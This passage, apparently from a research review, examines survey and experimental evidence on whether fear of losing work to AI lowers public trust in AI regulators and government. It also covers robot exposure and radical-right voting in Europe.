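Party could explain some of the link, since Democrats are more likely than Republicans both to expect fewer jobs and to doubt policy. A rough estimate of party's effect assumes that the two answers are unrelated within each party. Multiplying the two percentages within each party, then combining the parties according to their size, gives the overlap that party alone would produce. On that assumption, 68 percent of the doubters would expect fewer jobs, compared with 63 percent of everyone else.

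Party differences alone would create a gap of about five points. If the gap CBS found is about that size, resentment isn't needed to explain it. A gap of 20 points would mean something besides party connects the two beliefs. CBS could settle this by publishing the two percentages behind the gap.

The question's wording is another possible explanation. CBS asked whether policy would ensure people use AI "in appropriate ways", and many respondents may consider replacing workers an inappropriate use. In the same poll, 78 percent thought AI companies were trying to replace human workers. Someone who expects workers to be replaced has good reason to say policy will fail, even if they don't resent any official. Asking whether the agency's staff are honest or competent would avoid this problem.

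### Job fears and confidence in regulators since 2024

If fear for jobs lowers trust in regulators, trust should have fallen as fear rose. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64 percent in August 2024 to 71 percent in June 2026. In Quinnipiac's, it rose from 56 to 70 percent in eleven months.

Confidence in regulators changed less. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI, up from 62 percent in 2024. Fox News (2026) had a Democratic and a Republican polling firm survey 1,005 registered voters in January. Sixty-three percent lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, about the same as in 2023.

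The similar size of Pew's two increases, seven points and five, is weak evidence that job fears drive distrust, because the five-point rise combines large movements in opposite directions. Among Republicans, the share with little or no confidence fell from 70 to 61 percent, while among Democrats it rose from 54 to 74 percent. If job fears explained this, Republicans would have become calmer about jobs while Democrats became much more alarmed. A simpler explanation is that Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden in January 2025, and people have more confidence in a government that their own party runs. That fits the account in which distrust comes first.

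Confidence in companies is another test, because workers who blame someone for AI would presumably start with the firms that build and sell it. In 2024, 59 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The figure was still 59 percent in 2026, after job pessimism had risen by about seven points. The share rose six points among Democrats and fell seven among Republicans, so the parties again moved apart.

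The best evidence on the other side comes from young adults in the Gallup survey. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of people aged 18 to 29 who expect AI to reduce jobs rose from 62 to 75 percent. Over the same year, the share who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30 to 20 percent, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 percent. Both changes were unusually large for one age group in one year. But young adults also became more likely to say that AI does more harm than good, so job fears may have been only one part of a broader change of mood. The trust figures are also about businesses, which, unlike regulators, can replace people with AI.

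Demand for regulation follows general attitudes to AI more closely than it follows fears about jobs. In Quinnipiac's poll, 81 percent of Gen Z adults (born 1997–2008) and 66 percent of baby boomers (born 1946–1964) expected fewer job opportunities, but similar shares of each, 78 and 74 percent, said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. In the Annenberg survey, 83 percent of people who expected AI to have a very negative effect on the country said the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 43 percent of those who expected a very positive effect.

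The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,241 of its respondents again a few months later. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share of them who thought the government had done too little rose by 3.4 percentage points, but the uncertainty range was −0.3 to 7.1, so there may have been no change. The method could detect larger shifts, since opposition to new data centers nearby rose by more than 12 points among the same people.

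Annenberg is also one of the few pollsters to have asked about creative work. In its spring survey, 43 percent expected AI to harm the creative arts over the next ten years and 22 percent expected it to help. Among people under 30, 53 percent expected harm. But the question was about the arts as a whole, and someone could expect AI to make films worse without caring whether illustrators get paid. The results are therefore very weak evidence of whether people fear that creative workers will lose work to AI.

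### People who use AI most

In Anthropic's poll, 54 percent of people who used AI every day at work were worried about job loss, compared with 70 percent of people who never used it. Hartley and colleagues found instead that heavier users were more afraid. But they asked workers to estimate their own chance of losing a job, whereas Anthropic asked about job loss as one of many possible harms from AI.

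Annenberg's spring survey suggests that AI users and non-users differ little in how much they worry about their own work. Among respondents with jobs, about 42 percent of heavy users, 39 percent of light users and 46 percent of non-users were worried about losing work or hours to AI. These gaps could easily be due to chance, because the sample had fewer than 200 non-users, many of them retired or otherwise not working.

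Anthropic also looked at the 6 percent of Americans who used AI daily both at work and in private life. They were less worried than the public about every harm on the list and more trusting of every institution, including AI companies. They were also much less likely to want AI development slowed or stopped. Yet 74 percent wanted the government involved in AI, about the same share as the public (71 percent).

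People with less fear of losing work wanted about as much government involvement, which is some evidence against the idea that job fear drives demand for regulation. The results fit somewhat better with the idea that fear lowers trust, because the less worried group was also more trusting. But these users were disproportionately young, male, urban and college-educated, and nearly two-thirds described themselves as early adopters of new technology. Their outlook may explain both their lower fear and their higher trust. To separate the effect of fear from that of outlook, Anthropic would have to compare worried and unworried people with similar habits.

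### Four sets of beliefs about AI and the economy

People who agree about how AI will affect the number of jobs may still disagree about how it will affect the economy. One person may expect AI to destroy jobs but make everything cheaper, while another expects it to destroy jobs and make everything worse. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the main combinations of these beliefs. YouGov surveyed 6,056 people for the study in November 2023, about half in the United States and half in Canada, with funding from a Canadian government research council and a center at the California Institute of Technology.

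The respondents watched a short video about ChatGPT and read about a company that adopts such software. They then predicted what would happen to the company's profits, the demand for its products and their quality and price, workers' skills, inequality between workers in the same occupation, wages and employment. The researchers applied latent class analysis, which sorts people into groups that can't be observed directly, to the answers of the 5,027 people with complete data.

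The method assumes that each person belongs to one of a few hidden groups, or classes, and that the typical answers of a class account for the way its members' answers go together. Within a class, knowing a person's answer about wages says nothing more about their answer on prices. The probability of any set of eight answers is then

P(y₁, …, y₈) = Σ π(c) · P(y₁ | c) · … · P(y₈ | c)

where the sum runs over the classes, π(c) is the share of people in class c, and P(y₁ | c) is the chance that a member of that class gives answer y₁ to the first question. A computer searches for the shares and chances that best fit the data.

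In a made-up case with two classes of equal size, 90 percent of the first class think AI replaces workers' skills and 80 percent think it lowers wages. In the second class, the figures are 30 and 20 percent. If the two answers are independent within each class, the probability that a person gives both is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 in the first class and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 in the second. The chance that someone who gives both answers belongs to the first class is therefore 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.06), or 92 percent.

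Borwein and colleagues chose four classes because adding more improved the fit less and less. Respondents chose up to three policies from a list of ten, so the last column of the table shows each group's priorities rather than every policy it would accept.

| Group | Share | What they expect from AI | Policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substituters | 37.5% | Firms profit, but AI replaces workers' skills, lowers wages and hiring, worsens products and raises prices | Keener than Complementers on regulating and taxing AI and on cutting immigration, especially of low-skilled workers |
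| Complementers | 33.5% | Workers get better at their jobs and products improve, though prices rise and hiring falls | Keener than Substituters on education and retraining, and on restricting trade |
| Uncertains | 17% | They don't know | Less keen than Complementers on restricting trade |
| Skeptics | 12% | AI makes little difference to anything | Least support for most measures, but not for cutting immigration |

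Regulating AI and retraining workers were the most popular policies overall. Complementers supported regulation too, although most of them see AI as a help to workers. Perceived displacement increases support for regulation, but many people who don't see AI as displacing workers also support it.

Substituters want less immigration, although immigrants did not build the software that Substituters expect to replace them. Borwein and colleagues suggest that Substituters may see immigrants as competitors for a shrinking number of jobs. If populist parties turn resentment over AI against migrants, as they did with earlier automation, regulators may escape some of the blame. The survey can't show whether this happens, because it didn't measure trust in those who would write or enforce the rules.

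In late 2023, with Biden in office, American Substituters in the study were more likely than Complementers to have voted for Trump in 2020. By May 2026, with Trump in office, Democrats were 18 points more likely than Republicans to tell CBS that AI would reduce jobs. The study and the CBS poll asked different questions and measured party differently. But if the reversal is real, expectations about jobs may depend on who governs, just as confidence in regulation does. The two could then rise and fall together without either causing the other.

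Party loyalty is only one possible reason for such a reversal. Voters may instead be responding to the Trump administration's close alliance with the big AI firms. Borwein and colleagues expected this alliance to change the pattern they had found, at least for a time. In Canada, the Substituters leaned toward the New Democratic Party, which has strong ties to trade unions, so job fears aren't inherently right-wing or left-wing.

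### Trust in one institution and another

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to addressing the relationship between fear of AI and trust in those who oversee it. It uses a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 American adults, which measured perceived risk through four statements about human extinction and harm to the respondent, to people in the US and to future generations. None of the statements was about job loss, though some people who agreed that AI might harm them personally may have been thinking of their jobs.

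Perceived risk was the strongest predictor of support for restrictions. With trust and personal characteristics held constant, people who scored one standard deviation higher on perceived risk scored 0.49 standard deviations higher on support for slowing AI development and 0.59 higher on support for banning its most advanced forms. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average.

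The study's conclusion that people who trust government more want more regulation holds only after adjusting for their trust in AI companies and in AI itself. Without that adjustment, people who put more trust in governments as a part of the AI system were *less* likely to support slowing AI down, with a correlation of −0.28. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship.) People who trusted governments also tended to trust both AI companies and AI, and those who trust the technology see less need to restrain it. When the researchers compared people with equal trust in companies and in AI, the relationship was slightly positive, at 0.09 standard deviations.

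The effect was larger, at 0.23, with an index that combined that question and two others about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. Those questions measure something different from trust, because a person can be convinced that Congress has the power to stop an AI company but won't use it.

People who saw more risk in AI tended to trust AI itself less (a correlation of −0.43), AI companies less (−0.39) and governments less (−0.31). This could be because resentment of AI spills over to the bodies around it, or because some people are wary of everything connected with AI. The researchers did not test for causes.

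In the seven-country survey by Lundgren and Tallberg, trust in government made no difference to whether people thought AI requires regulation. This may be partly because the need for regulation is easy to agree with, whereas Bullock and colleagues asked about slowing AI development or banning parts of it. People who expected AI to affect them personally also more strongly preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation. That would fit workers who fear for their jobs, but patients who hope for a new drug could equally expect AI to affect them.

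Lundgren and Tallberg also found that well-educated, well-paid professionals and managers preferred government over company rule-making more strongly than everyone else did. People with less education, income and status favored safety more strongly but were less inclined to want the government to make the rules. This might discourage union organizers who expect worried workers to look to a regulator.

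All these studies treat trust as something people have more or less of. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) examined what goes with a good opinion of AI, using answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries to the latest round of the World Values Survey. It found that trust in some institutions went with a better opinion of AI, and trust in others with a worse one. The survey asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity, and 57 percent of those who gave an opinion said it was good.

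Flanders and Nungsari trained a computer model to predict each person's opinion of AI from their other survey answers. Given one person who thought AI was good and one who thought it was bad, the model correctly identified which was which about 77 percent of the time. The best predictor by far was whether the person thought science and technology make the world better. People who trusted others and had confidence in social media tended to see AI more favorably. But some measures of confidence in government and political leaders were associated with slightly less favorable opinions of AI, after the model accounted for the other answers.

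They describe two routes to a favorable view of AI. In the first, which they call stewardship, people may welcome AI because they trust their institutions to govern it well. In the second, which they call substitution, people may welcome it because they distrust human officials and hope that machines will be less corrupt or biased. They cannot tell from their data which route anybody took. The second route reverses the usual story about resentment, because a person who has lost faith in officials might become fonder of AI.

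The model describes correlations between answers and doesn't identify causes, and many of the smaller results varied by country. A person's opinion of AI is also not the same as their opinion of the agency that regulates it. The study is mainly useful here as a reason not to combine trust in the government, companies, experts and the media into a single score, because a worker's distrust of one might not affect their view of another, or might even improve it.

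### Trust in a named safety body

A search of research papers found no survey that measures trust in a named AI safety body and breaks down the answers by fear of losing work. Such a survey would have to account for how little many people know about who is in charge of AI. When Quinnipiac asked whether the people or organizations leading AI development represented their interests, 47 percent said no, 5 percent said yes, and 46 percent said they didn't know enough to answer. A question about a testing institute would probably leave even more people guessing, and their guesses might reflect their opinion of government in general.

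Anthropic asked the same 51,993 people to rate their worry about job loss and to say which institutions they trusted to make decisions about AI, but the published results don't break down trust by worry. As an approximate test, Anthropic could compare worried and unworried people within each party, separately for trust in AI companies, the federal government and independent experts. If worried people trusted only the companies less, that would suggest they hold the companies responsible. If they also trusted the government and the experts less, spillover would be a more plausible explanation, although people who distrust everybody may also be quicker to worry.

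## Experiments that change what people believe about AI and jobs

Polls don't settle whether fear of losing work makes people distrust those who oversee AI, because worried and unworried people differ in many other ways. Researchers can get around this with experiments, in which they randomly choose some people to read a text, learn a fact or try a tool that might change how they see AI and jobs. The rest get something else or nothing, and everyone then answers the same questions. Because the groups were chosen at random, a sizable difference in their answers should come from what each group was given.

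The main experiments of this kind have measured trust in democracy or politicians, and support for rules on AI. None reports an effect on trust in an AI regulator, so they are only indirect evidence of what the call-center worker thinks of a testing agency.

### Trust in democracy after reading about job losses

*Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) begins with survey answers from 37,079 people in 38 European countries. People who thought AI destroys more jobs than it creates were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, even after the researchers adjusted for political views, attitudes to technology and personal background.

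The interviews took place in April and May 2021, before ChatGPT was released, as Tognetti (2026) notes in *AI job fears linked to lower trust in democracy*. Europeans were only slightly pessimistic, with an average answer of 3.16 on a five-point scale where 3 was neutral, according to ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy*. Opinion still leaned the same way five years later, when Pew surveyed 37 countries, as Lippert (2026) reported in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*.

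A link in one survey could also mean that discontented people expect the worst from AI, so the researchers ran an experiment. They randomly gave 1,202 people in the UK one of two descriptions of the future. In one, called the labor-replacing frame, AI destroyed more jobs than it created, and in the other it created more than it destroyed. They then repeated the experiment with 1,200 people in the US. Both samples were nationally representative, and the researchers had registered their plans in advance.

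In both countries, people who read the labor-replacing text reported "greater erosion of trust in democracy" and said they were less willing to engage politically with future AI developments. An earlier version of the paper described the same pattern among 400 Americans, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

The result could mean two things, because "erosion" is ambiguous. Participants may have reported that they themselves trusted democracy less, or they may have judged how much trust would erode in the future they had read about. The call-center worker could predict that mass job losses would reduce the country's trust in democracy and still rate his own trust in parliament the same as the day before. The press offices of both universities involved use the first reading, describing the result as lower trust in democratic institutions.

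The size of the effect makes the second reading more plausible. ScienceBlog describes it as "very large", which by a common convention means at least 1.2 standard deviations. At 1.2, the average reader of the labor-replacing text would report more erosion than 88 percent of the people who read the other text. It would be very surprising if one short text moved people's own trust in democracy that far, but much less so if people gave very different forecasts for two opposite futures.

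The experiment also had no neutral group that read nothing about jobs, so it is unclear whether the gloomy text lowered trust, the hopeful one raised it, or both. Since many people already expected AI to destroy jobs, the hopeful text may have been the bigger surprise.

Even on the stronger reading, democracy is much broader than an AI agency. A person who loses faith in parliament may still believe a laboratory's test results. Americans in Anthropic's poll trusted independent experts far more than the government. The University of Vienna, where Raff and Fuchs work, notes that the study did not examine the psychological mechanism behind the effect.

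### Demand for rules after a politician's speech

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024, just before the US presidential election. A neutral group of about 3,300 people read nothing, and the others each read one of three short speeches by an invented politician.

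In the optimistic speech, the politician expects higher productivity and new jobs, and promises to promote automation and AI. In the pessimistic speech, the same politician predicts fewer jobs, lower wages and worse conditions while "tech tycoons" collect the benefits, and promises to protect workers. In the balanced speech, the politician calls the impact uncertain and promises to do both. Participants had to answer questions about the speech correctly to continue the survey.

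The table shows how each speech changed people's answers, in percentage points, compared with people who read none.

| Speech | Want politicians to intervene on AI and automation | Mention job losses as a concern | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8 (could be chance) |

Even without a speech, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic speech raised this by 6.7 points, or about 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect by the usual convention. The gap between the pessimistic and optimistic speeches was 9.3 points, and more than a quarter of it came from the optimistic speech lowering support for intervention. Battiston and colleagues could not have known this if they had compared only the two speeches, as Granulo and colleagues did with their texts.

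The effect also varied by country. The pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention by 10.8 points in Italy and 6.3 in the United States. In Germany the rise was 2.7 points, which could be due to chance.

Fear for one's own job doesn't seem to explain the rise, because the speeches did not significantly change people's estimates of their chance of losing their own job to technology within five years. The speeches seem to have raised concern about workers in general, mostly among people who had started out optimistic. The Substituters whom Borwein and colleagues identified already expect AI to replace workers, so they would have learned little from the pessimistic speech.

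Support for specific policies is more informative, because "intervene" is a vague word. Among people who made fewer than three mistakes on the questions about the speech, support for taxing firms that use robots rose by 4.9 points after the pessimistic speech and fell by 1.9 after the optimistic one, though the fall could be chance. But support for regulating AI and social media more strictly or breaking up big technology companies rose by about the same amount after both speeches, 4.6 points after the pessimistic one and 4.4 after the optimistic one. Hearing a politician talk about AI made people want more control over the industry, whether or not the politician predicted job losses. One reason may be that the survey described the stricter regulation in terms of privacy and data, which would not help the call-center worker.

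People who distrust politicians may also want them to stay out of AI altogether. When the researchers sorted people's written arguments, they counted mistrust of politicians, such as "Policy makers aren't engineers", among the reasons not to intervene. In the model by Aghion and colleagues, people who distrust officials can still want regulation because they distrust business more, but some of these respondents evidently don't want it.

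At the end of the survey, Battiston and colleagues asked how much people trusted the government, political parties, unions and tech tycoons, but the results they report are about policies and petitions. Comparing the trust answers across the four groups, including the neutral one, would show whether a gloomy speech about jobs lowers trust in government.

*Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) uses a spring 2024 survey of 11 countries. In every country, a majority wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, from around 60 percent in Italy and South Korea to more than 80 percent in the UK. Respondents also considered different scenarios for AI at work. Demand for strict rules was highest when AI eliminated jobs without raising firms' profits, and it fell sharply when AI also created new jobs.

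Respondents seem to have asked whether anyone gained enough to justify the losses. If anger at greedy companies were their main motive, this pattern would be odd, because they should have wanted the strictest rules when firms profited from the layoffs. The scenarios changed opinions on both the left and the right, including among radical-right voters. But the answers don't show what respondents thought of the regulators.

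### Withdrawing from politics or joining in

Granulo and colleagues conclude that seeing AI as destroying jobs makes people less willing to take part in decisions about it. Battiston and colleagues found something different when they offered people a choice of three Change.org petitions, which supported promoting AI, protecting workers, or both.

Of the people who read no speech, 45 percent were willing to sign one of the petitions. The pessimistic speech made no detectable difference, while the optimistic and balanced speeches made people less willing. The share willing to sign was 3.8 points higher among readers of the pessimistic speech than among readers of the optimistic one, and in the United States the gap was 7.5 points. Granulo and colleagues made a similar comparison, also partly in the United States, and found the opposite.

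The most likely reason is that Battiston's pessimistic speech included a promise to protect workers. Such a promise gives listeners something to support, while a prediction of job losses alone may leave them thinking that nothing can be done. If so, gloomy news doesn't necessarily drive people out of politics, and its effect depends partly on whether someone also offers a remedy.

The two teams also measured different things. Signing a petition takes seconds, but engaging politically with AI could mean attending meetings or following legislation for years. Granulo and colleagues had no neutral group, so the difference they found could come from the hopeful text, which may have made AI look like an opportunity worth getting involved in.

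Stated willingness is a poor guide to action. Almost 43 percent of participants in Battiston's survey, about 4,900 people, said they would sign a petition, but only 320 of them, about one in fifteen, did so on the website. The survey company did not let the researchers put the link next to the question, so people saw it only on the final screen, when some had probably lost interest. The researchers could not match signatures to speeches, so they could not tell whether the pessimistic speech produced more real signatures than the others. The same caution applies to Granulo and colleagues, who measured only willingness.

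The pessimistic speech did mobilize some groups. Willingness to sign a petition rose 6.7 points among people over 65 and 5.1 points among people not in work, education or training. Many people in these groups are retired and have no job to lose to AI. The researchers tested many groups, so one or two of these results could be due to chance, but they fit the other sign that people were thinking of workers in general rather than themselves.

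### News about one's own occupation

In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh (2023) ran an experiment with 4,284 American workers that came closer than a speech about the economy to telling people their own jobs were at risk. They first asked each worker to estimate the chance, from 0 to 100 percent, that automation, robots and AI would cost them their job, or stop them from finding one, within ten years. The average answer was 35 percent.

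Then they told a randomly chosen group of the workers the average risk for their occupation, calculated from other workers' answers to a 2020 survey. Some of the group read that the figure came from expert economists at Oxford, and others that it came from people in similar jobs. Both were true, because economists at Oxford had analyzed the survey. The label made little difference.

The 40 percent figure was bad news for someone who had guessed 10 percent before reading it, and good news for someone who had guessed 70 percent. The workers who read nothing had also given their guesses, so the researchers could account for what each person believed beforehand.

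Reading a figure 50 to 100 points above their own guess led workers to prefer an average income tax rate 4 points higher, and more than doubled the basic income they wanted the government to pay everyone. It also made them more likely to say they would join a union, but not more likely to plan on retraining or changing occupation.

In Golin and Rauh's experiment, good news increased workers' trust in politicians. Good news also raised their desire to vote in the next presidential election, and bad news lowered it. The rise in trust is the closest these experiments come to evidence that job fears affect trust in the people who govern. It counts against the account in which distrust comes first, which predicts no such effect. But Golin and Rauh do not report a fall in trust after bad news. They also tested many outcomes, so this result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

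The experiment partly supports Granulo and colleagues on participation, since frightened workers became less keen to vote, but they also became keener to join a union. The call-center worker might stop voting and still go to union meetings, and a survey that covered only voting would count him as having stopped participating.

Golin and Rauh's figures also show how far ordinary surveys can exaggerate the effect of fear. Among workers who received no information, those with no fear of losing their job wanted an average income tax rate below 15 percent, while those certain of losing it wanted about a third. If fear caused the whole gap of roughly 18 points, news that raised a worker's estimated risk by at least 50 points should raise the preferred tax rate by at least 9 points. The actual increase was 4 points. Some workers probably didn't believe the figure they were given, which would explain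 part of the shortfall. The rest suggests that fearful workers differ from others in ways unrelated to fear.

Other researchers have struggled to change these beliefs. Anil Menon, a professor at the University of California, Merced, and a colleague told randomly chosen Americans in March 2024 that experts expected job-threatening AI to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. A fourth group saw no date. The people who expected it within two years were not significantly more alarmed than those who expected it in 36 years, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. Menon called beliefs about automation "stubborn". Perhaps a forecast about professions in general is too remote, and workers respond only to news about their own occupation.

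### Using ChatGPT and watching AI at work

People also learn about AI by using it, and Hartley and colleagues found that workers who used it more were more afraid for their jobs. An experiment can show whether use causes the fear. For *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) recruited 1,041 working-age adults in the UK in July 2023, all with ChatGPT accounts. They asked about half to use ChatGPT for three office tasks and told the others to do the tasks without it. The tasks were to improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answer questions about a complicated passage.

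On average, using ChatGPT did not make participants more afraid of losing their jobs. It made them 5 to 8 points more likely to see AI as good for themselves and in general, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of it. They wanted more government help with retraining and placed themselves further to the left politically. Haslberger and colleagues suggest participants expected to benefit from AI themselves but worried about other people.

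In this experiment, demand for limits on AI fell while average job fear stayed the same, so the two do not have to move together. But among people without a university degree, the share who feared losing their job to someone better with technology rose from 6 percent without ChatGPT to 14 percent with it. Among graduates it fell from 11 to 8 percent, which could be chance. People with less education may have seen the software and imagined a colleague who could use it better.

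The participants had signed up for ChatGPT before most people had, so they were probably more enthusiastic than average. Most were not experts, though. Only 30 percent used it at least once a week, and 23 percent said they never used it. The ChatGPT of 2023 was also far weaker than later versions, so repeating the experiment might frighten more people.

In an unpublished 2025 experiment, the political economist Massimo Anelli and three colleagues showed workers videos of a language model performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. According to Battiston and colleagues, the videos affected support for policies that restrict the technology, such as an automation tax or AI regulation, but not support for classic redistribution. Haslberger and colleagues cite a survey experiment by Aina Gallego and others in which information about technological risks raised support for slowing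 technological change but not for compensating people who lose out from it.

This may explain some of the disagreement over what people want from the state. A person who has just polished an email with ChatGPT sees a useful tool, and thinks of retraining for those who can't use it. A translator who watches a video of AI translating sees it doing her work without her, which paying for retraining doesn't address. To confirm this explanation, researchers would have to show both situations to workers in the same occupation.

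### Job losses and catastrophic risks

If worry about jobs crowded out worry about cyberattacks and biological weapons, the public might see the agencies that test AI for those dangers as a distraction from the harm that matters. Critics of the AI industry have long complained that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from its immediate harms in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three experiments with more than 10,000 people in total, they showed participants news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate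 harms. Participants remained more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout.

So people can worry about both. An illustrator who is angry about losing commissions has just as much reason to fear a cyberattack on her bank. But "immediate harms" is a broad category, and the result doesn't show how people would divide a budget between an agency that tests AI models and one that helps displaced workers. They could worry equally about both problems and still resent the government for funding only one.

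Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, while messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. Losing a job, by contrast, is easy to imagine. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation and other organizations that want the public to press for AI regulation, so they have an interest in finding messages that work, but no obvious reason to favor messages about jobs over those about extinction.

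Trippenbach and colleagues hope that campaigns about everyday harms will build demand for rules that also reduce catastrophic risks, but they don't consider how this could backfire. Suppose a campaign persuades the call-center worker to demand AI regulation because of his job, and the government responds with an agency that tests models for their ability to help make weapons. His job would still be unprotected, and he may conclude that the campaign used him. This might be the most direct route from job fears to distrust of an AI agency, and no one appears to have tested it.

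They also suggest why job fears and distrust so often occur together. In their view, most people see AI as part of a social and economic system that makes life harder and less secure, rather than as a separate problem. Wealthier people trust institutions more and are more optimistic about AI, because the system works for them. Poorer people trust institutions less, are more likely to feel a grievance and are more skeptical of AI. If this is right, a message about AI and jobs mostly stirs up an existing grievance. However, they base the idea on survey patterns and didn't examine it in their message test.

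### How long the effects last

Of these researchers, only Battiston and colleagues report a follow-up survey. About two months after the first survey, they questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no difference between the groups in demand for intervention or in support for any particular policy. Between the two surveys, Donald Trump won the US election and the German government fell.

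The follow-up had too few people to rule out a small lasting effect. If the four groups were about the same size, each had roughly 750 people, and chance alone could produce a gap of nearly five points between any two of them. An effect that had shrunk from 6.7 points to 3 could easily have gone unnoticed. Even then, most of the change would have disappeared within weeks.

Resentment over lost work may not fade as quickly. People constantly hear about AI and jobs from the news and from relatives, and some of them lose work. One more text adds little to that. In Battiston's survey, 66 percent of the people who read no text already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. An experiment of this kind measures the effect of the extra text but not the effect of everything people experienced in the previous two years, which could make the effect of job fears on trust look smaller than it is. A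 layoff may also affect people differently from a text, and studies of regions where robots replaced factory workers can follow that kind of loss through several elections.

Other features of these experiments can make the effects look larger than they would be in everyday life. Participants have to pay attention, whereas most people skim past a news story about AI. Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, particularly when the questions come straight after the text. An immediate answer may reflect only what a person was thinking about at that moment.

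The same limits apply to attempts to restore trust. In LMU's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026), Granulo suggests telling people that the future of AI is not predetermined and that they can shape it through democratic choices. He and his colleagues did not test that message, since their hopeful text described AI as creating jobs. Battiston's balanced speech comes closer, because the politician calls the future uncertain and promises to steer it. It made people 3.5 points less willing to sign a petition.

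## Robots, votes and satisfaction with government

Industrial robots spread quickly through factories in western Europe and the United States from the mid-1990s. Some workers lost their jobs to robots, and many younger people never got the kind of factory job their parents had. These losses built up over many years and several elections.

Most research on the political effects of robots concerns votes for radical-right parties, such as the National Front in France and the Freedom Party in Austria. Votes are a poor measure of trust in an institution, but Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019), in *We Were the Robots*, also examined what people exposed to robots thought of government and democracy. Their working paper covered 14 western European countries, and the version published in 2021 covered 13.

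### Working out who was exposed

Anelli and colleagues point out that scoring people by how easily a machine could do their current job can miss those who have already lost work to robots. A man who loses a well-paid job in a car plant to a robot may become a janitor in a fast-food restaurant. Machines are bad at that job, so he would be classed as safe. If he finds no work, he has no occupation to score, and the measure leaves out the people robots hurt most.

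So they worked out what each person would probably have done for a living in the early 1990s, before most of the robots arrived. Their exposure score is

E = ΔR × Σ p(j) · θ(j)

p(j) is the chance, estimated from labor force surveys, that somebody of the same age, sex and education in the same region worked in occupation j at that time. θ(j) is a score for how easily machines could take over occupation j, and the sum runs over all occupations. ΔR is the proportional growth in the country's stock of industrial robots over the two years before an election.

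Two invented people live in the same industrial region. One is a man of 50 who left school at 16, and the other is a woman with a degree. Based on job patterns in the early 1990s, he has a 50 percent chance of operating a machine (θ = 0.9), a 30 percent chance of being a clerk (0.8) and a 20 percent chance of doing care work (0.2). Weighting each chance by θ and adding the results gives 0.45 + 0.24 + 0.04 = 0.73. Her chances of doing the same jobs are 10, 30 and 60 percent, which gives 0.45. If the country's stock of robots grew by 20 percent, multiplying each sum by 0.2 gives an exposure of 0.146 for him and 0.09 for her.

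The score does not depend on a person's current work. A young man who would have taken a job at a car plant in 1992 scores high even if he has never worked in one. He is in the same position as a graduate whom a firm would have hired in 2021 but who never learns that software now does the job.

Anelli and colleagues used two sets of values for θ. One came from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford, who had estimated each occupation's probability of computerization. The other came from a 1997 survey that asked workers whether new technologies would create or destroy jobs. The second set measures perceived displacement, averaged by occupation, and it gave the same pattern of results with somewhat smaller effects.

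### Why they used other countries' robots

High exposure to robots might be correlated with radical-right votes even if robots don't cause them. Firms buy more robots when business is good, and voters may lean toward mainstream parties in good times, which would hide part of any effect. Strong unions influence votes and may also affect how many robots firms buy.

To get around this, Anelli and colleagues used the pace at which other countries installed robots as a stand-in (an instrumental variable) for the pace at home. A welding robot that suits car makers in Sweden will probably suit car makers in Italy, so adoption abroad helps to predict adoption at home, but Swedish firms don't buy robots because of Italian politics. The researchers predicted each person's exposure from the foreign figures, then checked whether people with higher predicted exposure voted differently. This removes the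 part of robot growth that came from a local boom or local politics.

The method assumes that foreign robots affect a person's vote only through robots at home. Cheap Chinese imports could violate this assumption, because they hit many of the same industries across Europe at about the same time. The results held when the researchers accounted for Chinese imports and when they used robot adoption in North America as the stand-in.

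The main analysis doesn't control separately for age, sex and education because they go into the exposure score, a weakness that no instrument can fix. Less educated men may vote for the radical right more often regardless of robots, and the estimated effect of robots probably includes some of that difference. Comparing people in the same occupational class with similar values reduced the estimated effect on radical-right voting by about a quarter.

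### Votes for the radical right in Europe

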